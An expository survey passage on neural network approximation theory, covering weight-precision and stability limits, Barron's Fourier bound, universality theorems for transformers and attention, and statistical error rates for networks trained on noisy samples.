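At each of about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ grid points, one can add a small bump of height about $\varepsilon$ to the target or leave it out. Each combination of choices gives a different Lipschitz function, so identifying one of them takes about $10^{10}$ bits, again ignoring constants. With only $10^5$ weights, each weight must store about $10^5$ bits, but a standard double-precision number has 64. If every weight has 64 bits, a fixed architecture needs at least about 160 million weights, however deep it is. The decoder also needs a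 steep ramp in place of the jump from one digit to the next. Reading 100,000 digits requires a slope of more than $3^{100{,}000}$, or about $10^{47{,}700}$, while the largest double-precision number is about $10^{308}$.

A ReLU network architecture needs a number of weights $W$ at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$ to approximate every Lipschitz function to within $\varepsilon$, even with unlimited precision. The proof uses the architecture's VC dimension, which is the largest number of points for which thresholding the network's output can produce every possible yes/no labeling. Goldberg and Jerrum showed in 1995 that the VC dimension is at most a constant times $W^2$. An architecture that can approximate every Lipschitz function must be able to reproduce every pattern of bumps at about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ points, so $W^2$ must be at least of that order.

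A sharper bound on the VC dimension, which takes depth into account, implies that the number of weights times the number of layers must be at least $\varepsilon^{-d}$, up to a logarithmic factor. In the example, a network with 100 layers needs about $10^8$ weights, each carrying about 100 bits. Yarotsky constructs networks that achieve this trade-off for any number of weights between $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$ and $\varepsilon^{-d}$. *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* (2019) extends this trade-off to any smoothness $s$, with $d/s$ in place of $d$.

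### Weights that jump when f barely changes

The weights of the spike network are values of $f$, so if every recorded value is off by at most $\eta$, the noise adds at most $\eta$ to the output error. Repeated noisy measurements are just as easy to use, because averaging them also averages the weights.

The base-3 weights are sensitive to both small errors and averaging. If the remaining error at the first fine point of a patch lies just below a rounding threshold, a change of one billionth in $f$ can alter the first digit and move the weight by $1/3$. If two noisy samples give the codes $0.1000\dots$ and $0.0000\dots$ in base 3, their average is $1/6$, or $0.0111\dots$ in base 3, so every digit after the first is 1 although both samples gave 0. An error in the stored weight also triples with each decoding step. Double precision holds about 33 base-3 digits, so after 33 steps the decoded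 digits are only rounding error.

The jump in the weights does not by itself make the output inaccurate. Weights computed exactly from slightly wrong values of $f$ give a network close to those values, and hence close to $f$. The jump is a problem for any procedure that operates on the weights, such as rounding them or moving them in small steps by gradient descent. Two nearly identical targets can have weights that are far apart, and the networks in between may compute something quite different.

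DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in *Optimal nonlinear approximation* (1989) that if the weights depend continuously on $f$, a uniform error of $\varepsilon$ requires at least a constant times $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ weights. For Lipschitz targets this is $\varepsilon^{-d}$, the size of the spike network, so any encoding of $f$ that uses asymptotically fewer weights must have jumps.

If a network's $W$ weights depend continuously on the target function, its worst-case error over Lipschitz functions is at least of order $W^{-1/d}$. The proof uses sums of $W+1$ bumps placed side by side in the cube, each about $W^{-1/d}$ wide and with height $h$ proportional to its width. Each bump is multiplied by a coefficient between $-1$ and $1$, and at least one coefficient is $1$ or $-1$. These sums are all Lipschitz, and together they form the surface of a cube in $W+1$ dimensions, which can be deformed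 into a sphere. By the Borsuk-Ulam theorem, a continuous map from this sphere to lists of $W$ numbers must send some pair of opposite points to the same list. So some function $f$ and its negative $-f$ receive the same weights and therefore the same network. At the top of a bump whose coefficient is $1$ or $-1$, $f$ and $-f$ are $2h$ apart, so the network misses one of them by at least $h$, which is of order $W^{-1/d}$.

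Continuity is a weak requirement, since a continuous map can still greatly magnify small errors. *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation* (Cohen, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) splits an approximation method into a map from $f$ to $W$ parameters and a map from the parameters back to a function, and requires both maps to be Lipschitz with a fixed constant $\gamma$. Both maps need this condition because a computer receives a noisy, discretised version of $f$ and then stores the parameters with limited precision, so errors enter at both steps.

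Under this condition, counting bits gives a lower bound on the number of parameters. Rounding each parameter to a grid of spacing about $\varepsilon/\gamma$ changes the final function by at most about $\varepsilon$, so a stable parameter carries only about $\log_2(\gamma/\varepsilon)$ useful bits. For $\gamma=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ that is about four bits, so a network needs billions of parameters to approximate a ten-input Lipschitz function, which takes $10^{10}$ bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that when the error falls as a power of $W$, a stable method cannot beat the accuracy that $W$ bits allow by more than a constant factor.

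They also show that the limit is nearly achievable for the mean-square error. If $W$ bits describe every function in a class to within some RMS error, then $26W$ parameters and two maps with Lipschitz constant 2 are enough to approximate the class within three times that error. This is also an existence result, and the maps need not be neural networks. According to *Nonlinear manifold approximation using compositional polynomial networks* (2025), computing the best parameters may be difficult or even infeasible in practice.

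Cohen and colleagues are not surprised that approximation rates can be fast when stability is not required. A single parameter can achieve any accuracy if varying it traces a curve that passes close to every function in the class, but finding the right point on that curve from data would be practically impossible.

Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*, give an explicit network with stable weights. It stores reference points $x_k$ with values $V_k$ and computes

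$$\hat f(x)=\tfrac12\Big[\min_k\big(V_k+L\|x-x_k\|\big)+\max_k\big(V_k-L\|x-x_k\|\big)\Big].$$

The minimum is the highest value at $x$ consistent with the stored points and the Lipschitz constant, and the maximum is the lowest. The formula takes their midpoint. Changing each $V_k$ by at most $\eta$ changes the output by at most $\eta$. With exact values at well-placed points, the number of nonzero weights again grows as $\varepsilon^{-d}$. With noisy data, each $V_k$ is an average of about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ labels from nearby inputs, so noise increases the number of samples needed but not the number of reference points.

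Stability does not guarantee the best accuracy on a particular target. Hong and colleagues compared their formula with ordinary trained ReLU networks on 50 noise-free samples with two inputs. The formula had a mean-square error of 0.0026, while a network with 64 neurons in each hidden layer had an error of 0.00006, about 40 times smaller. The targets in this test were functions of a single weighted sum of the inputs, which is what a neuron computes. For such targets, the worst-case error over all Lipschitz functions is far too pessimistic.

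### Barron's bound

Andrew Barron described a large class of favourable targets in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1993). The Fourier transform $\hat f(\omega)$ measures how much of the wave with frequency $\omega$ the function $f$ contains. Barron weighted each wave by its frequency and added them all up,

$$C=\int |\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega .$$

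If $C$ is finite, then for every $m$ some network with one hidden layer of $m$ sigmoid neurons has a mean-square error of at most $(2rC)^2/m$ on a ball of radius $r$. The exponent of $m$ does not depend on the dimension. For $r=C=1$, 400 neurons are enough for an RMS error of 0.1 whether there are ten inputs or a hundred, though the number of weights grows from 4,800 to 40,800.

The proof uses random sampling. Along its own direction, a wave of frequency $\omega$ is a function of one variable whose total rise and fall on the ball is at most $2r|\omega|$, so a mixture of steps reproduces it. Adding up the waves makes $f$, apart from a constant, an average of steps of height at most $2rC$. If $m$ of these steps are drawn at random and averaged, the expected squared error at each point is at most $(2rC)^2/m$, so at least one choice of $m$ steps has a mean squared error over the ball no larger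 than that. Steep sigmoids then replace the steps. The output weights add up to at most $2rC$ in absolute value, so the accuracy here does not depend on storing long codes in them.

A limitation of Barron's bound is that it needs $C$ to be finite and small. The Gaussian bump $e^{-|x|^2/2}$ has $C\le\sqrt d$, but for other functions $C$ can grow exponentially with the dimension. Barron showed that $C$ is finite on a bounded region if the function has continuous derivatives up to order about $d/2+2$, which means seven derivatives for ten inputs. For a target with $s\approx d/2$ derivatives, the classical count $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ is about $\varepsilon^{-2}$, the same power of $\varepsilon$ as in Barron's bound.

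The class still contains functions that are much less smooth, such as suitable functions of one weighted sum, and for these the gain is real. It excludes every function with a kink, because a finite $C$ requires a continuous slope. A single ReLU neuron is therefore outside the class, although a ReLU network represents it with no error. Most Lipschitz functions of ten variables are also outside it or have a very large $C$, since networks with a few thousand ordinary weights cannot store $10^{10}$ bits.

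Barron also showed that older methods, which fix $m$ functions in advance and adjust only their coefficients, as in fitting polynomials, have a worst RMS error over functions with a given $C$ that falls no faster than $m^{-1/d}$. With ten inputs, halving that error can take 1,024 times as many functions, whereas halving a network's error takes four times as many neurons. The network needs fewer because the weights inside its neurons can also be adjusted, which is the part of training that is not convex. In 1994 Barron extended the analysis to networks fitted to noisy samples.

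### Turning an algorithm into a network

A function may also be easy to approximate because a short calculation produces it, which smoothness and Fourier content don't capture. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, from June 2026, measures a function by the size of a circuit that computes it. A circuit is a fixed sequence of elementary operations, such as addition, multiplication, division, roots and maxima, without loops.

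The paper's condition for universality, that the nonlinearity is not a straight line, covers architectures with attention and layer normalisation as well as plain feedforward networks. The nonlinearities must also be tame in a sense borrowed from mathematical logic, meaning that any subset of the line definable with them consists of finitely many intervals and points. This rules out the sine on the whole line, because its zeros are infinitely many separate points.

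The proof of the quantitative theorem builds the network by replacing each operation in the circuit with a small block of neurons and keeping the wiring. If the circuit computes $f$ within $\varepsilon$, the network computes it within $2\varepsilon$, and the size of the circuit determines the size of the network. The theorem assumes at least one nonlinearity that is not piecewise linear. If that nonlinearity is smooth, the number of neurons needed for $x^2$ does not grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The difference quotients from Leshno and colleagues' proof give a square using a few neurons with large weights that nearly cancel. A ReLU network needs the sawtooth construction, in which the number of neurons grows as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

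One of the paper's examples compares $\sqrt x$ on $[0,1]$ with a typical path of Brownian motion, a continuous random curve that jitters at every scale. Both can change by about $\sqrt h$ over a distance $h$, so a theory based on this kind of regularity gives about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ neurons for both. The circuit theorem gives about $\varepsilon^{-1}$ for the square root. However, joining the points of the graph of $\sqrt x$ at $x=(j/n)^4$ for $j=0,\dots,n$ with straight lines gives an error of at most $1/(2n^2)$. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$, this takes 71 ReLU neurons in one hidden layer, compared with 10,000 from $\varepsilon^{-1}$ and 100 million from $\varepsilon^{-2}$. The example shows that the square root is far easier to approximate than its roughness suggests, but the circuit theorem gives only an upper limit on the number of neurons needed.

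The example of shortest paths is more striking. Given the lengths of all direct links between $k$ places, the task is to find the shortest distance between every pair. With ten places there are 45 inputs. The map is Lipschitz, and the generic count of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ weights for a continuous choice of weights gives $10^{45}$ at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The Floyd-Warshall algorithm solves the problem by checking, for each place $v$ and each pair $i,j$, whether going through $v$ is shorter:

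$$D_{ij}\leftarrow\min(D_{ij},\,D_{iv}+D_{vj}).$$

That is about $k^3$, or 1,000, updates. For fixed $k$, the number of weights in the paper's compiled networks grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. A ReLU network computes minima exactly, so its size does not need to grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

The paper concludes that approximation power is "a baseline rather than a differentiator", and recommends comparing architectures on symmetry, stability, scalability and how well they train. This is right for whether an architecture can approximate a function at all, and for approximation rates up to constant and logarithmic factors under the paper's assumptions. The theorem doesn't cover convolutional and graph networks, because they restrict the weight matrices. Depth can also improve approximation at a fixed number of weights, as Yarotsky's trade-off between weights and layers shows, although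 that gain depends on unstable weights.

The size counts do not include the precision of the weights, the sensitivity of the output to errors in them, or training time. A circuit must also be known before it can be compiled. Someone who has only noisy examples of link lengths and shortest distances knows that a network of about a thousand operations exists, but the theorem does not show how to find its weights from the examples.

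## The transformer theorem of 2020 and its successors

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, such as the words of a sentence or the readings of a sensor, and returns a sequence of the same length. Each token is a list of $d$ numbers, so a sequence of $n$ tokens has $dn$ numbers. The theorem of 1989 applies to a feedforward network that reads all $dn$ numbers as one list. But a transformer applies the same weights to every token, and tokens influence one another only through an operation called attention, so it is not obvious that a transformer can approximate every continuous function from sequences to sequences.

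### Attention and the order of tokens

An attention head has three weight matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. For token $x_i$ it returns a weighted average over the whole sequence,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\,Vx_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{(Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_j)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}e^{(Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_l)}} .$$

The softmax turns the scores $(Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_j)$ into positive weights that sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If $Q$ is ten times larger, the scores are 20, 10 and 0, and the first weight exceeds 0.9999. A head with large enough parameters can therefore pick out a single token, and several of the proofs below rely on this.

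A transformer block adds the outputs of one or more heads to each token, then applies the same small feedforward network to every token separately and adds that output too. Nothing in the block depends on the order of the tokens, so swapping two tokens swaps their outputs and changes nothing else, a property called permutation equivariance. A network of these blocks therefore gives the word "dog" the same output in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", and cannot approximate a function that gives "dog" different outputs in the two sentences.

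The usual remedy is a positional encoding, which adds to each token a vector that depends only on the token's position. Suppose the token values lie between 0 and 1, and the encoding adds $2j$ to every entry of the $j$-th token. The third token's entries then lie between 6 and 7, which identifies its position. Any function of the ordered sequence can therefore be written as a permutation-equivariant function of the shifted tokens.

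### Three stages

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019, presented at ICLR 2020) that transformers with positional encodings can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a compact domain. Without positional encodings, transformers can approximate any continuous permutation-equivariant function that is zero outside a bounded region. Two attention heads per block and four hidden neurons per feedforward network are enough, and only the number of blocks grows with the required accuracy.

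The proof has three stages. First, feedforward layers round each token entry down to a multiple of a small step $\delta$, which divides the inputs into small cubes. Attention layers then replace each token with a code that identifies the token and the whole sequence. Finally, feedforward layers map each code to the value of the target function in that cube.

The second stage matters most, because it is the only one in which tokens interact. Suppose the tokens are single numbers $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and a head's score for the pair $(i,k)$ is a large multiple of $z_k(z_i-b)$. The largest number gets the highest score if $z_i$ is above the threshold $b$, and the smallest gets it if $z_i$ is below. The difference between the outputs of two such heads with different thresholds is the largest number minus the smallest for tokens between the thresholds, and 0 for all others. A layer can therefore shift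 the tokens with one value and leave the rest unchanged.

With $\delta=0.1$, let the rounded tokens be 0.2 and 0.5. The layer for the value 0.2 adds $10\times(0.5-0.2)$ to the first token, which becomes 3.2. The layer for 0.5 then adds $10\times(3.2-0.5)$ to the second, which becomes 27.5. A last layer adds 1,000 times the largest entry to both, giving the codes 27,503.2 and 27,527.5. If the first token had been 0.3, the codes would have been 18,502.3 and 18,518.5. The second token is 0.5 in both cases, but its code changes because the first token changed.

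For permutation-equivariant targets, the number of blocks is of order $n\,\delta^{-dn}/n!$. For ten tokens of one number each and $\delta=0.1$, that is about 27,600, ignoring constants. If order matters, the factor $n!$ disappears and the count is $10^{11}$. Yun and colleagues call these counts optimal because the network must memorise a value for every cube. Their argument assumes that each weight stores one value, but Yarotsky's deep networks use fewer weights by storing many values in each.

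Yun and colleagues doubt that real transformers, which have a fixed number of layers, compute such codes exactly. In an experiment with BERT, a 12-layer language model, replacing the first one or two attention layers with convolutions, which mix only nearby tokens, improved performance, but replacing more made it worse.

### An average error with finite p

The theorem measures the error by

$$\Big(\int \|f(X)-g(X)\|_p^p\,dX\Big)^{1/p},\qquad 1\le p<\infty .$$

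For $p=2$ this is essentially the RMS error for evenly spread inputs. The theorem holds for every finite $p$ but does not cover the uniform error, and the construction fails on some inputs.

One failure occurs when two tokens round to the same value, since the codes then stop working and the network outputs 0. With ten one-number tokens, this happens on about 37% of the input volume for $\delta=0.01$ and on less than 0.5% for $\delta=0.0001$. An error of size $B$ on 0.45% of the volume contributes about $0.07B$ to the $L^p$ error for $p=2$, but about $0.95B$ for $p=100$. As $\delta$ shrinks, this contribution vanishes for each fixed $p$, while the uniform error stays at $B$. In text, such collisions are common however small $\delta$ is, since a sentence that uses "the" twice contains two identical tokens. Positional encodings remove this problem by making repeated words distinct.

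A second failure remains because a real transformer is continuous, so its rounding has steep ramps instead of jumps. In the example above, as the first token moves from the cell at 0.2 to the cell at 0.3, the second token's code must move continuously from 27,527.5 to 18,518.5. On the way it passes 18,918.9, the code for the sequence 0.7, 0.9, where the network returns roughly the target's value for that unrelated input. These ramps can be as thin as desired, so, like the narrow spike in the one-input network, they hardly affect the average.

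### Universality from attention alone

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed the feedforward layers in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*. They proved that two attention layers, each preceded by linear maps, are universal in the L^p sense and, in an appendix, in the uniform sense.

The method makes an attention head approximate a ReLU that levels off at both ends. Let $z=w\cdot x+t$ be the input to such a neuron, and place $m$ evenly spaced anchors $L_k$ on the interval $[a,b]$ of possible outputs. The squared distance from $z$ to an anchor is $z^2-2zL_k+L_k^2$. Since $z^2$ is the same for every anchor, the nearest anchor has the smallest $-2zL_k+L_k^2$. This expression is linear in $x$, and a query-key product can compute it. The softmax then selects the nearest anchor, with an error of at most $(b-a)/m$ plus a softmax error. With 100 anchors, a margin of 11.5 between the best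 score and the next keeps every softmax weight within 0.001 of a perfect selection. When two anchors are tied, the head returns a mixture of them, which is harmless because they are neighbours. Many such heads form bumps over a grid of inputs, and the second attention layer selects the stored value of $f$ at the nearest grid point.

At NeurIPS 2025, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation*, needed only one attention layer with a single head, again after a linear map, and proved a uniform bound. Write the whole sequence as one list $Z$ of $dn$ numbers and choose grid centres $v_j$. The scores are $R\,(v_j\cdot Z-\tfrac12|v_j|^2)$ for a large constant $R$, and the stored values are $f(v_j)$. Completing the square shows that the output is approximately

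$$g(Z)=\frac{\sum_j f(v_j)\,e^{-R|Z-v_j|^2/2}}{\sum_j e^{-R|Z-v_j|^2/2}} ,$$

an average of stored values in which nearby centres count most. The highest score belongs to the nearest centre, so the head divides the input space into cells and assigns each its own value.

The bound is uniform because the output stays accurate near the boundaries between cells, where the network averages the values of neighbouring centres, all close to $f(Z)$. In Yun and colleagues' construction, by contrast, neighbouring cells can have distant codes. For one input, 63 centres at the midpoints of equal intervals and $R=126{,}000$ give almost exactly the staircase network for $\sin(2\pi x)$, with the same logistic ramps and an error below 0.05.

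"Attention alone" needs a qualification in both papers. The linear map before attention reads the entire sequence and uses different weights at different positions, whereas the layers of a standard transformer process each token separately. The theorems therefore need no positional encoding, but the network works for only one sequence length, and the linear map grows with the number of centres. For ten one-number tokens, a grid with ten cells per side has $10^{10}$ centres. If $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz and the relevant inputs fit into $M$ balls of radius $\varepsilon/(3L)$, Liu and colleagues' construction needs only about $dnM$ parameters.

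They also trained small networks with one attention head on image datasets with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise. The norms of $Q$ and $K$ fell steadily as the noise grew. In the formula, smaller weights correspond to a smaller $R$ and so to averaging over more centres. This result is consistent with the partition picture, but the networks also contained feedforward layers, so the experiment doesn't show that the trained heads worked that way.

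### Contexts of any length

A theorem for a fixed sequence length $n$ allows a different network for each length. Zhao warns that universality does not imply that a representation remains reliable in longer contexts. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2025) proved a theorem in which one transformer works for every length, in *Transformers Are Universal In-Context Learners*.

"Transformers are Universal In-context Learners" describes a context of $n$ tokens as a probability distribution $\mu$ that puts weight $1/n$ on each token. The target is a continuous function of $\mu$ and the current token $x$, where two distributions are close if moving a little mass a short way turns one into the other. If the tokens lie in a compact set, a deep transformer can approximate any such target uniformly over all distributions, including those with infinitely many tokens. The transformer needs both attention and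 feedforward layers. For tokens of dimension $d$ and $d'$ outputs, it uses at most $d'$ heads and internal tokens of dimension at most $d+3d'$, whatever the accuracy.

The proof uses the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, which generalises Weierstrass's result on polynomials. If a family of continuous functions on a compact set contains the constants and can tell any two points apart, then sums of products of its members approximate every continuous function. Here the family consists of single heads applied to one-number summaries $u_j=a\cdot x_j+b$ of the tokens. Such a head computes

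$$\frac{\sum_j u_j e^{cu_j}}{\sum_j e^{cu_j}}=\frac{d}{dc}\log\sum_j e^{cu_j},$$

and these values for all directions $a$ and all $c$ determine the distribution of tokens. The feedforward layers multiply the heads' outputs by approximating squares. The theorem gives no rate and no bound on the size of these layers.

The notion of continuity in *Transformers Are Universal In-Context Learners* excludes some simple functions. A context of 999 zeros and a single 1 has almost the same distribution as 1,000 zeros, but the largest token is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. No single transformer of this kind can therefore compute the largest token accurately at every length. Including every token twice also leaves the distribution $\mu$ unchanged, so the network cannot count tokens. The paper assumes tokens from a compact set, and *Universal Approximation of Measure-to-Measure Operators by Pushforwards*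 (2026) extends the approach to tokens anywhere in $\mathbb{R}^d$, for suitable compact sets of distributions.

Language models use masked attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026) proved an approximation bound for masked attention that holds uniformly over all sequence lengths, using one attention block and one ReLU network. Their sequences are samples of a continuous curve over a fixed time span, so a longer sequence is a finer sample. As length grows, the outputs must also converge to those of one continuous operator on curves, a condition they show is necessary.

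The network must receive the position $i/n$ as part of the token. If position affects only the attention scores, every head averages identical values on a sequence of identical tokens, and every position gets the same output. A target whose value at position $i$ is $i/n$ runs from nearly 0 to 1, so for long sequences the largest error is at least about one half.

The paper found that several physical time series fit the assumption of continuous curves at the scales it measured, but the input embeddings of text did not. The theorem therefore doesn't directly explain language models. The paper also gives a guarantee for learning from $N$ sequences, assuming smoother targets and an exact empirical risk minimiser. The bound on the RMS error is proportional to $(\log\log N/\log N)^{\beta/(d+2)}$, where $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the target. For $\beta=d=1$, this factor falls only from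 0.58 to 0.49 as $N$ grows from a million to a trillion.

### A bound on sensitivity

A network's Lipschitz constant limits how much errors in its input can change its output, but standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) proved that for tokens of bounded size, the constant can grow like $\sqrt n$ with sequence length $n$. If every token attends only to the first, moving that token by 1 moves each of the $n$ outputs by 1, so the whole output moves by $\sqrt n$. On ordinary text, the sensitivity of attention layers in BERT and GPT-2 grew more slowly, roughly like $n^{1/4}$.

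A uniform approximation theorem guarantees that some network $g$ is within $\varepsilon$ of an $L$-Lipschitz target everywhere on the domain. An input perturbation of size $\eta$ that stays inside the domain then changes the output of $g$ by at most $L\eta+2\varepsilon$. But a network trained on data need not be close to the target, so this bound may not hold for it. A bound that follows from the architecture alone holds for whatever weights training returns.

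Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, presented at ICML 2026, built such an architecture. For a query token $x$ and context tokens $y_j$, their attention layer computes

$$x-h\sum_j\alpha_j(x)\,Ay_j ,$$

where the weights $\alpha_j(x)$ are the softmax of the scores $x\cdot Ay_j$ and $h$ is a step size. The sum is the gradient of the convex function $\log\sum_j e^{x\cdot Ay_j}$, so the layer takes one step of gradient descent. With one-number tokens, the derivative of the sum is the variance of the values $Ay_j$ under the weights $\alpha_j$, which lies between 0 and the largest $|Ay_j|^2$. If $h$ is at most 2 divided by that maximum, the layer's derivative lies between $-1$ and 1, and the layer never moves two queries further apart. The feedforward layers follow the same pattern.

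The theorem covers every real-valued target function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and $C$-Lipschitz in the context. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, some network with the same two constants is uniformly within $\varepsilon$ of the target. The distance between two contexts is the average distance that tokens must move to turn one into the other. An error of at most $\eta$ in every token, including the query, therefore changes the network's output by at most $(1+C)\eta$, regardless of context length. If one context token in a thousand is off by 1, the output changes by at most $C/1000$.

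The proof combines networks by taking maxima and minima, because the maximum or minimum of two 1-Lipschitz functions is also 1-Lipschitz. The product argument from the 2025 theorem does not work here, since a product of two 1-Lipschitz functions can be much steeper than either. The proof covers only one output number because lists of numbers have no natural maximum.

Furuya and colleagues also give up the free choice of $V$, which must equal the matrix $A$ that determines the scores. The permitted step size depends on the range of the tokens that reach each layer, and this range is hard to estimate. The linear maps before and after the transformer can increase the Lipschitz constant, and the theorem covers only networks that satisfy both bounds as a whole. It does not provide a way to enforce $C$ during training or a bound on the size of the network.

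### Exact values and free weights

Like the classical theorems, all these approximation theorems assume that the target is known exactly and the weights can be chosen freely. Yun and colleagues' last layers contain a value of $f$ for each cube, and Liu and colleagues' head stores $f(v_j)$ for each centre. If each stored value were a single noisy label, a large $R$ would reproduce the noise, as the staircase network did. A smaller $R$ would average several labels, as attention can do with noisy examples in a prompt, but in the theorem $R$ depends on the continuity of $f$, not on the noise. The learning guarantee for masked attention uses samples instead of exact knowledge of $f$, but it still assumes that someone can find the best-fitting weights.

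## Least-squares training on noisy labels

Least-squares training is a search for the network with the smallest average squared error on $N$ noisy labels. White (1990), in *Connectionist nonparametric regression*, proved that for an arbitrary target, the mean-square error of the best-fitting network tends to zero if the number of neurons grows with $N$ at a suitable rate.

*Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) outlines how such a proof works. By universal approximation, the best network with $m$ neurons approaches $f$ as $m$ grows. By the law of large numbers, the training error of any network fixed in advance approaches its test error as $N$ grows. But the fitted network depends on every label, and a network that has memorised the labels has a training error of 0 however large $N$ is. The proof therefore needs a uniform law, in which the largest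 difference between training and test error over all networks with $m$ neurons tends to zero. Covering the class with finitely many small balls and applying the ordinary law to the centre of each gives this uniform law. If $m$ grows slowly enough, the largest difference still tends to zero, and the network with the smallest training error has nearly the smallest test error in its class.

This argument gives no rate of convergence. Geman and colleagues found that such proofs led to prohibitively large sample sizes. They also point out that the argument concerns the true minimiser of the training error, not the output of backpropagation, the usual training algorithm.

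### Barron's bound with noisy samples

Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, supplied a rate for targets whose Fourier constant $C$ is finite. For a fitted network with one hidden layer of $m$ sigmoid neurons, the expected mean-square error is at most of order

$$\frac{C^2}{m}+\frac{md}{N}\log N .$$

The first term is the approximation bound from 1993. The second is the estimation error, which is roughly the number of weights divided by the number of samples.

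To see where the second term comes from, suppose training chooses among $K$ candidate networks, one of which is $f$ itself. Take a candidate $g$ whose mean-square distance from $f$, averaged over the sample inputs, is $\delta^2$. On average its training error exceeds that of $f$ by $\delta^2$, but the label noise adds a random part with standard deviation $2\sigma\delta/\sqrt N$. If the noise is Gaussian, the probability that $g$ nevertheless fits the labels better than $f$ is at most $e^{-N\delta^2/(8\sigma^2)}$. With $K$ candidates, the probability that any network at distance $\delta$ or more beats $f$ is at most $K$ times as large, which is small once $\delta^2$ is somewhat above

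$$\frac{8\sigma^2\ln K}{N}.$$

Barron's estimator chooses from a finite set because it restricts the weights to a grid. There are about $md$ weights, and the number of grid values for each grows as a power of $N$, so $\ln K$ is proportional to $md\ln N$. McCaffrey and Gallant soon showed that the grid is unnecessary.

More neurons reduce the first term and increase the second. The best $m$ is about $C\sqrt{N/(d\log N)}$, and the mean-square error is then of order $C\sqrt{(d/N)\log N}$. With a million samples, ten inputs, $C=1$ and the unstated constants set to 1, the best $m$ is 85. Each term is then about 0.012, so the RMS error is about 0.15. If $C$ is unknown, $m$ can be chosen from the data by penalizing the number of bits needed to describe the weights, and the bound keeps the same order.

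Barron assumes that the labels lie in a known bounded interval. Yes-or-no labels with random errors satisfy this assumption. For them, $f(x)$ is the probability of a "yes" at $x$, and no single label equals $f(x)$.

The exponent of $N$ does not depend on the dimension, but $C$ can. Barron notes that $C$ grows exponentially with $d$ for many products of $d$ one-variable functions, and suggests that networks with more layers may handle some of these. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, notes that a Fourier series estimator can also reach this rate.

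### Choosing the number of weights

The same trade-off gives the rate for targets of smoothness $s$. The Taylor-polynomial networks described earlier reach a uniform error of $\varepsilon$ with about $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ weights, so $W$ weights leave a squared error of about $W^{-2s/d}$. With $\sigma=1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the total is

$$W^{-2s/d}+\frac{W}{N}.$$

The two terms are equal when $W^{(2s+d)/d}=N$, which means $W=N^{d/(2s+d)}$. The mean-square error is then of order $N^{-2s/(2s+d)}$, Stone's minimax rate.

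For a Lipschitz target with one input and a million samples, a network needs about 100 weights and has a mean-square error of $10^{-4}$, or an RMS error of 0.01. With ten inputs, it needs about 100,000 weights and has an RMS error of about 0.3. Reducing that RMS error to 0.01 requires a mean-square error of $N^{-1/6}=10^{-4}$, or $N=10^{24}$ samples.

No other method can do much better, because the noise hides features of this size. Dividing the ten-dimensional cube into small cubes of side 0.32 gives about 100,000 of them, so each holds about ten of the million samples. The average of ten labels with noise of standard deviation 1 has a standard error of 0.32. A Lipschitz function can rise or fall by roughly that much within one small cube, and ten labels are too few to detect such a change reliably.

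Yarotsky's very deep networks are subject to the same limit. They approximate Lipschitz functions with a squared error of about $W^{-4/d}$, so they need far fewer weights. But their VC dimension can be as large as $W^2$, which replaces $W$ in the estimation term. Balancing $W^{-4/d}$ against $W^2/N$ again gives a squared error of about $N^{-2/(2+d)}$. With ten inputs and a million samples, the balance is at about 300 weights instead of 100,000, but the RMS error is still 0.3.

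Geman and colleagues measured the trade-off on handwritten digits by training networks of each size on repeated samples. As they added hidden neurons, the average of the fitted networks became more accurate, but the individual fits scattered more widely around it. The scatter fell again for the largest networks, which had at most 24 hidden neurons. They suspected that this drop came from incomplete convergence and their decision to stop training early.

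### Schmidt-Hieber's theorem

Schmidt-Hieber (*Annals of Statistics*, 2020) proved that deep ReLU networks reach the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, for targets of any smoothness. This was not obvious, because ReLU networks are piecewise linear, and piecewise linear methods usually gain nothing from smoothness beyond two derivatives. Deep networks avoid this limit because they can multiply accurately, which lets them build the higher-order polynomials needed to exploit the extra smoothness.

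The theorem assumes standard Gaussian label noise and inputs in the cube $[0,1]^d$. All weights lie between $-1$ and $1$, which rules out the long codes in Yarotsky's weights and limits the number $K$ of distinguishable networks. An error in one weight can still grow from layer to layer, so a deeper network needs a finer grid. With $\ell$ hidden layers, $\ln K$ is about $W\ln(NW^{\ell})$, and the estimation error grows in proportion to depth.

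Write $\phi_N$ for the target rate, which is $N^{-2s/(2s+d)}$ if smoothness is the only assumption. The theorem requires:

- at least a certain multiple of $\log N$ hidden layers, and at most a multiple of $N\phi_N$;
- hidden layers at least of order $N\phi_N$ wide;
- a number of nonzero weights $W$ of order $N\phi_N\log N$.

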